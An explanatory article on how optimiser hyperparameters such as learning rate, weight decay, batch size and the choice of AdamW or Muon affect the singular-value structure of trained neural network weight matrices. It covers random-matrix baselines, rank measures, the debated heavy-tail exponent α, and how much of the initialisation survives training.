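# How optimiser settings shape the structure of trained neural network weights

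## What a trained weight matrix contains and which settings act on it

A neural network is a sequence of layers, and each layer stores most of what it has learned in a table of numbers called its weight matrix. The layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by the matrix, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry. The result is the input to the next layer. Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, studied a small network with five weight matrices, the middle three with 256 rows and 256 columns. It learns to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Large language models also contain weight matrices, but they have more of them and the matrices are larger.

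Before training, these matrices hold random numbers. Training changes them in many small updates, each a step towards a lower loss (a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are). The person who trains the network chooses settings called hyperparameters in advance, including how large the updates are, how many examples go into each one, how strongly the weights shrink during training, and which rule turns errors into updates. These settings affect both how well the network performs and the structure of its matrices. Under some settings a few strong patterns dominate a trained matrix, while under others the matrix is hard to distinguish from the random numbers it started with.

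### A matrix as a sum of patterns

"Pattern" has an exact meaning here. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into a sum

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

in which each term is one pattern. The vector v is an input direction, u is an output direction, and the singular value σ is the pattern's strength. All the v's have length one and stand at right angles to each other, and so do the u's. To apply the matrix to an input, one measures how much of each v the input contains, multiplies by σ, and adds up the corresponding amounts of u.

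The 2×2 matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is the sum of a matrix with 1.5 in every entry and a matrix with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). The first is a pattern of strength 3, which turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3). The second has strength 1 and leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. Every other input is a mixture of these two. In this symmetric example, each pattern's input and output directions are the same, but in a real weight matrix they generally differ. Deleting the weaker pattern changes every entry by 0.5 and leaves a matrix that responds only to the (1, 1) component of an input.

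A 256×256 matrix has 256 such patterns. The list of their strengths is called the spectrum, and most evidence about how settings shape weights comes from spectra.

### The update rules

The gradient g of a weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape, in which each entry is the rate at which the loss changes as the corresponding weight increases. Computing it over all training examples at every step takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages it over a small random batch and moves the weights a short distance in the opposite direction. *Towards Guided Descent* (Nagwekar, 2025) derives this rule and its descendants from classical optimisation. Most current optimisers also shrink the weights. In the general form given by *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025), the optimiser multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, then subtracts η times an update matrix that differs between optimisers.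 Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay.

SGD: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηg

AdamW: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Muon: W ← (1 − ηλ)W − η orth(M)

In AdamW, m̂ is a running mean of each weight's gradient and v̂ is a running mean of its square, so each weight moves by its mean gradient divided by its typical gradient size. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. In Muon, M is a decaying sum of past gradients (the momentum), and "orth" keeps the patterns of M but sets all their strengths to roughly one. PyTorch's *Muon*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, restricts the rule to the two-dimensional weight matrices of hidden layers and uses a standard method like AdamW for everything else, such as biases and embeddings. Implementations also rescale the step according to the matrix's shape. For instance, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025)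 multiplies the step by the square root of rows over columns when the matrix has more rows than columns.

The 2×2 matrix above shows what the rules do differently. Suppose it is the gradient at the very first step, and ignore ε.

| Rule | Update matrix (rows) | Strengths of its patterns |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 and 1 |
| AdamW, first step | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 and 0 |
| Muon, exact | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 and 1 |

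SGD passes on the gradient's strengths, while Muon makes them equal. AdamW works on each entry separately, without regard to patterns, so its effect on the strengths depends on the entries' signs. It removes the weaker pattern in the table's example, but it equalises the strengths of a gradient with rows (3, 1) and (1, −1), changing them from about 3.2 and 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.4. Muon equalises strengths less exactly in practice than in the table, because implementations approximate it with a short repeated polynomial, the Newton–Schulz iteration. With PyTorch's default coefficients and five repetitions, the table's two strengths become about 0.75 and 1.13.

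These rules alone don't determine what a matrix looks like after a hundred thousand steps, because the gradients change as the weights do. But they are the rules that matter at present. *On MUON optimization* (2026) notes that the top-ranked language models with a disclosed optimiser all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, with the Muon family clearly ahead.

### The weight-decay convention

From here on, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, as in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*. The defaults there are η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, which shrink each weight by one part in 100,000 per step.

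Other sources define λ differently. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), who introduced AdamW in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, define decay as multiplication by 1 − λ, without the learning rate. As Lee points out, their λ corresponds to the product ηλ here. *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) writes this product as a single symbol, λₑ = ηλ. In MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay*, the decay setting is also the shrinkage itself. Its default for AdamW is 0.00001, which equals PyTorch's default of 0.01 times a learning rate of 0.001. Copying 0.01 from PyTorch to Composer therefore shrinks every weight by one per cent per step, a thousand times too much. Composer logs a warning for settings of 0.001 or higher.

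If the learning rate is raised tenfold and λ is left alone, the shrinkage per step also rises tenfold under the PyTorch convention but stays the same under the folded one. Two papers can therefore both report "the effect of the learning rate" when only one of them held the shrinkage per step fixed.

A second ambiguity concerns the L2 penalty, an extra term in the loss equal to λ/2 times the sum of squared weights. In plain SGD, adding this penalty is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that the two differ in Adam, the predecessor of AdamW. Adam also divides the penalty's gradient by each weight's typical gradient size, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others.

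### What adds up to a trained matrix

Apply the SGD rule T times with fixed η and λ, starting from the random matrix W₀, and collect the terms. Write ḡ for the gradient over the whole training set at the weights of each step, and g for the gradient that the batch actually gave. Then

W_T = (1 − ηλ)ᵀ W₀ − η Σ (1 − ηλ)ᵀ⁻ᵗ ḡₜ − η Σ (1 − ηλ)ᵀ⁻ᵗ (gₜ − ḡₜ)

where the raised T and T − t are powers and the sums run over the steps t. The first term is what remains of the initialisation. The first sum is what the network learned from the data as a whole, and the last is accumulated gradient noise, the residue of having looked at a few examples at a time. Nothing in this is an approximation. For AdamW and Muon one puts their update matrices in place of the gradients, with the wrinkle that both rules are nonlinear, so the noise need not average out to zero.

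Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, interpret the same algebra as a moving average, in which the weights of an AdamW network are an average of its recent updates over a window of about 1/(ηλ) steps. The window is 100,000 steps with the PyTorch defaults and 1,000 with Lee's settings of η = 0.001 and λ = 1. By step 4,000 under Lee's settings, the factor multiplying W₀ has fallen to about 2 per cent, and most directions of the random initial weights have disappeared from every layer except the first.

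With this formula one can say where each setting acts:

- The learning rate multiplies both sums and, through ηλ, sets how fast the first term fades, so it reaches all three parts.
- The schedule, which changes η during training, decides how much each step's update counts in the final sum; *Straight to Zero* (2025) shows that this share depends on the whole schedule and not on η at the step in question.
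- Batch size acts first of all on the noise, because averaging over B independently drawn examples divides its variance by B.
- Weight decay shrinks the initialisation and all old updates, learned and noisy alike, by the same factor.
- The optimiser determines how the learned part and the noise spread over patterns.

These assignments are only a starting point, because some settings also affect terms they were not assigned to. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (Das, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with image classifiers in which smaller batches also weakened the influence of the initialisation, although the batch size does not appear in the first term. This happens because the sums depend on the initial weights and on how noise has moved the weights since. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) includes this dependence in its theory by treating a trained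 matrix as the initial random matrix plus a series of learned patterns that are functions of that initial matrix. The initialisation can therefore affect the trained weights long after its own term has shrunk to nothing.

A finished matrix shows only the sum of the updates and what remains of the initialisation. Many researchers treat it as a random part plus a structured part with few patterns. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) does so too, but calls the split a modelling device and does not claim that real vision networks have this form. The distribution in its title describes the spectrum of a purely random matrix. The random-looking part could come from the initialisation or the updates. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) attributes it to the initialisation, on the grounds that most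 weights change little in training. That is plausible for a short run with weak decay. In a run many times longer than 1/(ηλ) steps, however, the starting matrix has decayed away, so anything that still looks random must come from the updates.

### Organised, interpretable and good

Weights are organised if they differ measurably from random numbers, for instance because a few patterns hold most of the strength. They are diffuse if the strength is spread over many patterns or entries and they have no obvious difference from random numbers. Organised weights are also interpretable if a person can say what a pattern does and confirm this by changing the pattern and seeing the output change as predicted. Performance is a separate property, measured on examples the network has not seen.

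Two theoretical studies show that a striking spectrum need not be meaningful, and that even a meaningful one need not indicate a better network.

Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, trained two-layer networks on a target that depends on only a few directions of the input, in one case a single direction out of 1,000. SGD produced strong patterns even in the part of the first layer that receives the irrelevant directions, where the inputs are pure noise as far as the target is concerned. The largest squared singular value there reached about 63, compared with an upper edge of 4 at the random start. In simulations the networks predicted new data better when the directions of this part stayed frozen at their random start. The setting is a special one, in which each example appears once, one at a time, but the result shows that strong patterns in trained weights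 don't always carry signal about the target.

Label noise can also structure the weights. *Learning the identity* (2026) analyses networks with more than two layers, trained without weight decay to reproduce their input from labels that are noisier along some directions than others. It predicts that singular values are proportional to the fourth root of the noise variance in the first layer and to the inverse fourth root in the last, and that they are all equal within each middle layer. A direction with 16 times the noise variance of another would therefore have twice the singular value in the first layer and half in the last. These two factors cancel, so the noise does not change the function the network computes. Someone who inspected only the first layer might well mistake its ranking of directions for a ranking of importance.

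Cases like these also limit how literally one can take "noise" in the three-part picture, since accumulated noise need not be spread evenly across directions. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) models gradient noise as random kicks to the singular values. Its predictions follow the measured values closely over training, and it attributes most of the remaining gap to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

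In ordinary networks the link between organisation and learning is stronger than the counterexamples suggest. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) trained image classifiers with different amounts of label noise. The largest singular values held what the networks had learned about the true rule, the intermediate ones held most of what they had memorised from the wrong labels, and the many small ones looked random. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared true with random labels and found that the middle layers concentrate on fewer patterns only when the labels are true. A concentrated spectrum is therefore evidence, though not proof, that a network has found a rule, but it does not show which rule.

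### Inspection, compression and fine-tuning

The spectrum of singular values determines how much work it takes to inspect a layer using SVD. If ten patterns account for nearly everything a layer does, a person can study just those ten. But when two hundred contribute about equally, SVD offers no natural starting point, though the layer may still be intelligible in terms that SVD does not pick out.

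Compression depends on the same fact. Storing ten patterns of a 256×256 matrix takes 5,130 numbers, against 65,536 for the full matrix. Whether the network stays accurate depends on how much of what it learned is in the patterns that are kept, and the results so far are encouraging. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* cites evidence that setting the random-looking singular values to zero does not reduce accuracy. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, networks reduced to their top patterns, with the final layer left intact, performed almost as well as the full networks.

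Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on new data. The pretrained matrix takes the place of W₀ in the formula above, so weight decay now shrinks the weights learned in pretraining. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, it shrinks every pretrained weight by about a quarter over 10,000 steps, not counting the optimiser's updates. Fine-tuning can also use a different optimiser from pretraining, and *MuonAll* (2025) proposes a variant of Muon for this stage.

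## Measuring structure in a weight matrix

It is hard to judge by eye whether a trained matrix is organised or diffuse. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Compute the spectrum of the matrix.
2. Compare it with the spectrum of a random matrix that has the same shape and the same variance of entries.
3. Compute summary numbers such as the stable rank.
4. Inspect the strongest patterns: which inputs they respond to and which outputs they produce.
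5. Remove patterns from the matrix, run the network, and see what changes.

The first three steps need only the weights. The fifth needs data and a working copy of the network, but it is the only step that shows whether the network uses a pattern. Most disagreement about these measures is over how much one can conclude without the fifth step.

### The random baseline

A random matrix also has strong and weak patterns. If the entries of an n×m matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values range from about s|√n − √m| to s(√n + √m), or from about 0 to 2s√n if the matrix is square. They follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, whose upper end is the noise edge. Singular values above this edge are outliers and are the candidates for learned patterns.

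Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, compared the weight matrices of several image classifiers with random matrices. One classifier had three hidden layers of 512 neurons and was trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Before training, the spectrum of its second hidden layer matched the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. After training, most singular values still followed a slightly adjusted version of that distribution, and a few lay beyond its edge. Most input directions also remained consistent with a random matrix, in which the entries of each direction look like draws from a normal distribution. Only the directions with the largest singular values clearly failed a test for this.

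The gaps between neighbouring singular values also matched random matrices, but this is weaker evidence. Loftus (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality*, computed a related gap statistic for an untrained network, a network trained on true labels and one trained on shuffled labels. The statistic was 0.53 for all three, so it doesn't distinguish a network that learned a rule from one that learned nothing.

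The baseline requires a value for s. The simplest choice is to set s to the standard deviation of the trained entries, or to use a copy of the trained matrix with its entries shuffled as the baseline. But learned patterns add to the variance of the entries. If they hold half of the sum of squared weights, the edge comes out about 40 per cent too high, and weaker patterns fall below it. Loftus takes s from the untrained matrix, but this value is too large once weight decay has shrunk the random part. Thamm and colleagues fit the edge to the bulk of the trained spectrum, which adds a free parameter.

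### When a learned pattern is visible in noise

Suppose a matrix is the sum of n×n noise, whose entries have standard deviation s, and one learned pattern of strength θ. When the input is a vector of length one in the pattern's own input direction, the pattern contributes an output of length θ, and the noise contributes an output of length about s√n in a random direction. The pattern is detectable in the spectrum only if θ is larger than s√n. Loftus calls this threshold by its standard name, the BBP transition, after the mathematicians Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. Above the threshold, the pattern produces a singular value of about θ + s²n/θ. Below it, the largest singular value stays at the noise edge, as if there were no pattern.

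For n = 1024 and s = 0.02, the threshold is 0.64 and the noise edge is 1.28. The table's last column gives the cosine of the angle between the true input direction and the one SVD finds (1 means identical, 0 means unrelated).

| Strength of the learned pattern | Share of squared weight | Singular value at which it appears | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% | none (the largest stays at 1.28) | about 0 |
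| 0.8 | 0.15% | 1.31 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.24% | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 2.0 | 0.94% | 2.20 | 0.95 |

A pattern of strength 1.0 thus appears just past the edge, though it holds only 0.24 per cent of the squared weight. Its measured singular value is 41 per cent above its true strength, and its measured direction is partly noise. These numbers are limits for large matrices. The general formulas, which also cover rectangular matrices, come from a 2012 paper by Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* (2025) cites that paper in its work on where to put the cut-off in trained networks.

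The pattern of strength 0.5 is invisible in the spectrum, but the network can still use it. When the input is the pattern's own direction, the noise contributes only about 0.02 along the pattern's output direction, while the pattern contributes 0.5. A next layer that reads only this direction receives a clear signal. A singular value measures the output across all 1,024 directions together, and the noise across all of them is larger. A matrix can therefore look diffuse in its spectrum and still contain what the network learned.

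Thamm and colleagues trained a network in a way that kept its weights close to their starting values, and the spectrum of its second hidden layer stayed almost exactly Marchenko–Pastur. The network still classified 50.4 per cent of new images correctly, compared with 55.2 per cent after ordinary training and 10 per cent by guessing. When they reset this layer alone to its starting values, accuracy fell to 42.3 per cent, so the layer had learned something that was not visible in its spectrum. They recommend subtracting the starting matrix before analysing the spectrum. In this network, the difference consisted of a random bulk and a few strong patterns. The subtraction requires a saved copy of the initial weights, which most published models don't include.

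Subtraction does not always help. If a network learns to copy another network whose weights are random numbers, a perfect copy also has random-looking weights, even though they contain everything there was to learn.

### Stable rank and effective rank

The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. For singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, it is (9 + 1 + 0.04)/9 = 1.12. The effective rank uses each singular value's share of the total, which here is 0.714, 0.238 and 0.048. It is the exponential of the entropy of these shares. The entropy (minus the sum of each share times its natural logarithm) is 0.727, so the effective rank is exp(0.727) = 2.07.

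This matrix has about one pattern by the first measure and about two by the effective rank. Both results are valid. They differ because the first measure squares the singular values, which gives the strongest pattern more weight and the second and third less than they have in the effective rank. Definitions of effective rank also vary, so values from two papers are comparable only if the definitions match. Loftus, for example, computes it from squared singular values, which gives 1.42 here, and then divides by the number of singular values, which gives 0.47.

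The two measures also respond differently to learning. A random 1024×1024 matrix has a stable rank of about 256 and an effective rank of about 820. Adding the pattern of strength 1.0 from the table raises the largest singular value, which lowers the stable rank to about 212 but barely changes the effective rank. The stable rank is therefore better for detecting a single strong pattern, while the effective rank reflects changes across the whole spectrum.

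The starting value also depends on the initialisation. Lee starts from random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all equal, so a 256×256 layer begins with a stable rank of 256. A matrix of the same size with independent random entries would begin at about 64. A fall from 256 to 60 could therefore mean only that the layer had changed from a random orthogonal matrix to one resembling independent random entries. In Lee's AdamW networks, the mean stable rank over layers 2 to 5 fell to about 6 or 7 by step 4,000, far below either baseline.

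Low rank alone does not show that a network has found a good solution. Loftus trained one network on true labels for handwritten digits and another on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. In the input layer, the normalised effective rank fell from 0.72 to 0.61 with true labels and to 0.47 with shuffled ones. The number of outliers distinguished the two networks much better, with 33 of 512 singular values for true labels and 389 for shuffled ones. In a convolutional network, true labels gave the lower rank instead. The normalised effective rank of the large layer before the output fell to 0.69 with true labels and only to 0.93 with shuffled ones.

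### Sparsity and block structure

Rotating a weight matrix into a different basis leaves its singular values unchanged but can change its sparsity. A matrix is sparse if a few of its entries account for most of its total magnitude. One can count the entries above a small threshold, but the result depends on the threshold chosen. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, needs no threshold. It is 0 if all entries have the same magnitude and close to 1 if only one entry in a large matrix is nonzero. Random entries centred on 0 give about 0.41 if they are normally distributed and about 0.33 if they are uniformly distributed.

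The inverse participation ratio measures how concentrated a unit vector is in a few of its entries. It is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries, so it is 1 if only one entry is nonzero and 1/m if m entries have equal magnitude and the rest are zero.

Sparsity and rank are independent. A 256×256 matrix with the same number in every entry has a Gini coefficient of 0 and a stable rank of 1, while the identity matrix of the same size has a Gini coefficient of 0.996 and a stable rank of 256. Both matrices are highly organised, but the Gini coefficient detects only the sparsity of the identity matrix, and the stable rank detects only the low rank of the constant one.

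Training settings also affect the level of these measures. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) tracked the Gini coefficient of the embedding weights (the weights that turn input symbols into vectors) at weight decays of 0, 0.1 and 1.0. The coefficient rose sharply at about the time the network learned the rule, even without weight decay, but stronger decay tended to raise its level. A rise within a run is therefore better evidence of learning than a difference in level between runs.

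A matrix has block structure if its rows and columns fall into groups such that most of the weight connects each group of inputs to one group of outputs. The natural measure is the share of squared weight inside the blocks. With four equal groups, the blocks cover a quarter of the matrix, so a random matrix scores about 25 per cent for any grouping fixed beforehand. An algorithm that searches for the best grouping finds a higher share even in noise, so the fair baseline is the result of the same search on a shuffled copy of the matrix.

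### Inspecting and removing patterns

In the first layer, one can inspect the input direction v of a pattern directly. If the inputs are images, v is itself an image, and if they are symbols, v gives one number for each symbol. In deeper layers, one has to collect the examples that produce the largest response along v and look for what they have in common.

The number of significant dimensions in a weight matrix can be informative by itself. In *The Weights Already Know*, Henry (2026) trained 1,569 networks and compared them with untrained ones of the same design. In all 240 successfully trained networks he checked on tasks with C classes, the first layer had exactly C − 1 significant dimensions, the number that C separate class centres span. This is draft work on one type of network and mostly artificial, easily separable tasks, so there is no reason yet to expect such a clean count in a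 language model.

One can test a pattern by subtracting its term σuvᵀ from the matrix and running the network on new examples. A good control is to subtract a pattern of the same strength in random directions. One can also remove the bulk and keep the outliers. Henry did something similar with weight decay, which shrank the random part to a thousandth of its initial scale while accuracy changed by less than 0.008.

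In some small networks with a known solution, discarding the bulk of a weight matrix's singular values and keeping only the largest stops the network from working. Thamm and colleagues also found that when the weights moved far from their initial values, the directions with the smallest singular values deviated from randomness, as those with the largest did.

A layer's spectrum alone determines little about how well a network performs. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, trained 100 networks on handwritten digits, each with five hidden layers of 512 neurons. They then replaced one trained layer at a time with either its own random starting values or new values drawn from the same distribution. Restoring the starting values of the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by only 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, whereas drawing new values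 lowered it by about 87 points, to roughly chance level. The two replacements have statistically identical spectra. Accuracy probably differed because the other layers had adapted to the particular random directions of the original matrix.

The same study tested the singular values (strengths) and singular vectors (directions) separately. When only the singular values could change during training, accuracy reached 37 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent when everything could change. When all singular values were fixed at one and only the directions could change, the networks still learned the task well. This is a strong reason to examine the directions as well as the summary numbers.

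### The heavy-tail exponent

Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a summary number, α, that is widely used and sharply criticised. Their open-source tool WeightWatcher squares the singular values of a layer, chooses a cut-off, and fits a power law to the squared values λ above it, in which density falls as λ to the power −α. Under this power law, half as many values lie above 2x as above x if α is 2, and an eighth as many if α is 4. A small α means a heavy tail, in which a few patterns are far stronger than the rest.

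*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports that early studies found heavy tails across almost 7,500 matrices from published models, and exponents that nearly all lay between 2 and 5. In a small network, smaller exponents went with better performance on new data. In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) puts the optimal exponent, α, near 2 and associates lower values with overfitting. He argues this partly on statistical grounds, because a power law with α at or below 2 has no finite mean and a few extreme values dominate any average. However, he describes the optimum at 2 as an empirical claim.

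α is appealing because it requires no data. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) uses it to look for overtrained and undertrained layers in a large language model. α can also track learning during a training run. In *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026), the α of a network trained on modular addition moved towards 2 after the network had fitted its training examples.

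Researchers agree less about which values of α are good. The Bielik report gives a range of 2 to 6, while *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 and associates higher values with a nearly random layer. In the digit networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, which reached 96.8 per cent accuracy, the average α of each layer was between 3.8 and 4.8. Most of these layers are well trained by the Bielik report's range but undertrained by the 2026 paper's.

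#### Does a power law fit?

Thamm and colleagues tested whether the tails follow power laws and rejected this in most of their networks. They concluded that α is a heuristic for describing spectra, not a real property of the tail. Mason-Williams and colleagues compared power laws with alternatives such as the lognormal distribution. In their small networks, the lognormal fitted significantly better in every layer. In large published models, the tests were mostly inconclusive. For GPT-2 Large, an older language model, they favoured neither distribution in any of 145 layers, which is not evidence for or against a power law.

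*Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* (2022) warns that a straight line on doubly logarithmic axes need not be a power law, and adopts WeightWatcher's fitting strategies to reduce the difficulties. The result still depends on the choice of cut-off. The standard estimate is α = 1 + k/Σ ln(λᵢ/λ_min), where k is the number of values in the tail and λ_min is the cut-off. For a tail of 1, 2, 4 and 8, it gives 1.96. If the tail starts at 2 instead, it gives 2.44. The effect is smaller with hundreds of values, but Loftus still found estimates from 1.47 to 1.87 for one typical trained network, depending on the share of values counted as the tail. Some software also omits the 1 in the formula, which lowers every result by one.

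#### Quality or training settings?

A more serious objection for anyone comparing hyperparameters is that α depends on the settings as well as on what the network learned. Loftus tested this on digit classifiers. In the first experiment, which kept the settings fixed and raised the share of wrong labels from 0 to 100 per cent, the α of one middle layer predicted 98.4 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In the second, all labels were correct and 180 configurations differed in width, depth, learning rate and weight decay. There, α predicted only 16.7 per cent of the variation, less than the 21.9 per cent that the overall size of the weights predicted. Accuracy ranged only from 91.1 to 98.6 per cent in the second experiment, which makes prediction harder, but people tuning a network are usually in this second situation.

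Several settings can change α without changing the network's quality. The privacy study notes that smaller batches tend to produce heavier tails, and *Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that the noise from large steps can itself make the weights heavy-tailed. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that networks initialised with a higher α also ended with a higher one. They think standard initialisation and SGD at least partly explain why good networks tend to have α in the same range.

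They also argue that α has no causal link to performance. After they replaced layers with random ones, α was unrelated to accuracy in the digit networks, in two image classifiers and in two versions of GPT-2. Six other measures, including the stable rank, were no more closely related to accuracy. They then trained digit networks with α kept between 2 and 6, 10 and 12, or 18 and 20, and all three groups reached similar accuracy.

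These experiments show that a layer can have a good α without being a good layer. They are less conclusive about ordinary training, which does not replace a finished layer with fresh random numbers. The networks with fixed exponents also performed worse than ordinary ones (about 90 per cent in the highest range, against 96.8), so the experiment does not settle whether the best networks need a particular tail.

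#### The defence

A month before this critique, Mahoney and others published a partial defence. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, concede that the existing measures lack a rigorous statistical justification, and derive a new score from Bayesian statistics. It uses only the final layer's weights. With its one free parameter at the best value, the score is a constant plus

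½ ln(arithmetic mean of the squared singular values / their geometric mean)

and lower is better. For the singular values 3, 1 and 0.2, the means are 3.35 and 0.71, and this term is 0.77. It would be 0 if all three were equal. Multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change it. Across image classifiers and two families of language models, the score correlated strongly with accuracy.

The formula reaches its minimum when the spectrum is completely even, so it does not inherently favour heavy tails. Wilson and colleagues introduce the heavy tail in a second step, by assuming a particular family of spectra and deriving an optimal heaviness within it. The derivation also assumes that the network fits its training targets exactly, which large language models generally don't. Because the formula scores the final layer, it can't justify interpreting α layer by layer. On confounding, the researchers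 describe the earlier successes of these measures as comparisons within groups of related models, which is a narrower claim than saying the measures track quality universally.

On this evidence, α is reasonable for tracking one layer through a training run, or for detecting bad labels when the settings stay fixed, but it is a poor way to rank networks that differ in learning rate or weight decay.

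### Common errors

Some mistakes come from overlooking that different weights can compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists changes to the weights that leave a network's output exactly the same. One is to reorder the neurons of a hidden layer and reorder the next layer's columns to match. This does not affect singular values, but it can hide blocks in a picture of the matrix. It also makes an entry-by-entry comparison of two separately trained networks meaningless unless their neurons are matched first.

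Rescaling is a second such change. In a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying a layer's weights and constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output the same but makes every singular value of the first layer ten times larger. Mason-Williams and colleagues dismiss all measures that depend on the size of the weights for this reason. The objection does not apply to the stable rank, the effective rank and α, because they depend only on ratios between singular values.

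Measures such as stable rank can change when neurons are rescaled by different factors, even if the network still computes the same function. For example, if a first layer has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), multiplying the first row by 10 and dividing the first column of the next layer by 10 leaves the function unchanged but lowers the first layer's stable rank from 2 to 1.01. A simple precaution is to rescale every neuron before measuring, so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length.

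Differences in shape can also look like differences in learning. In Loftus's experiments, an untrained 784×512 layer had a normalised effective rank of 0.72, while an 8192×256 layer fell from 0.98 to 0.69 after training on true labels. Judged by the final value alone, the trained layer would seem about as random as the untrained one, despite its large change. Dividing each measurement by its value for a random matrix of the same shape corrects for this. Very small layers need extra care, because a layer with ten outputs has only ten singular values, too few for a reliable tail fit.

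Some weight matrices can't be interpreted on their own. In a language model's attention layers, one matrix turns each word's vector into a query and another turns it into a key, but the model uses only the products of queries and keys. Suppose the query matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), and the key matrix has rows (0.25, 0) and (0, 1). Each has a stable rank of 1.06, which suggests a single dominant pattern. But their product is the identity matrix, which treats both directions equally and has a stable rank of 2. When two matrices follow each other with no nonlinearity in between, it is better to compute the spectrum of their product than of each matrix separately.

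## How much of the random starting weights survives training

A trained matrix can look diffuse simply because training never removed its random starting values. Weight decay removes them at a rate that can be calculated from the optimiser settings alone. The updates can also overwrite them, but the extent of this has to be measured.

### The survival factor

When the learning rate changes during training, the factor (1 − ηλ)ᵀ on the starting matrix W₀ becomes a product over all T steps:

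(1 − η₁λ)(1 − η₂λ)…(1 − η_Tλ) ≈ exp(−λ·Ση)

where Ση adds up the learning rates of all steps. The approximation works because ln(1 − x) is close to −x when x is small. Half of the start is left when λ·Ση reaches 0.69, and 1 per cent is left at 4.6.

Suppose η = 0.0003, λ = 0.1 and training lasts 100,000 steps. At a constant rate, Ση is 30, so the exponent λ·Ση is 3. A cosine schedule lowers the rate from its peak to zero along half a cosine wave. The average rate is then half the peak, which halves the exponent to 1.5.

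| Peak η | λ | Schedule | λ·Ση | Start left by decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | constant | 3 | 5% |
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | cosine to zero | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.0003 | 0 | either | 0 | 100% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | constant | 1 | 37% |

The last row uses PyTorch's defaults for AdamW, which leave over a third of the starting weights after 100,000 steps. Batch size also matters if the number of epochs (passes through the training data) is fixed, because larger batches mean fewer steps. Doubling the batch size in the first row halves the steps to 50,000 and leaves 22 per cent of the starting weights instead of 5.

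Leftover noise also raises the strength a learned pattern must have for SVD to detect it. Two networks with equally strong learned patterns could therefore look different only because one was trained with more weight decay.

### How updates overwrite the start

For a single weight w with the loss ½h(w − w*)², where w* is the best value and h is the curvature, the gradient is h(w − w*), so each SGD step multiplies the distance to w* by 1 − ηh. Over training, the starting value's contribution is multiplied by about exp(−h·Ση), so h has the same effect as λ above. With no weight decay and a constant rate of 0.0003, 5 per cent of the starting value again remains after 100,000 steps if h = 0.1, and all of it remains if h = 0.

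Some layers have many directions with zero curvature. For one example, the gradient of a weight matrix is an error vector times the transposed input vector, so every row of an SGD update is a combination of inputs. If the inputs to a layer 256 wide stay within the same 20 directions throughout training, the updates never reach the other 236. Along those, the matrix is still W₀, shrunk only by decay. It will look mostly random, although none of that randomness affects the output on the training data. (AdamW rescales each entry separately, so its updates can leak into the unused directions.)

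In a real network the curvature differs between directions and changes during training, so there is no comparable formula for the whole matrix.

### Dependence on the starting scale

Das and colleagues measured the combined effect indirectly, through the trained network's accuracy. They trained ResNet-9, a small image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They drew the starting weights with standard deviation σ_w divided by the square root of the number of inputs, and varied σ_w from 0.1 to 2.5 in 25 steps. If accuracy after training still depends on σ_w, training has not erased the scale of the starting weights. They call this dependence initialisation memory.

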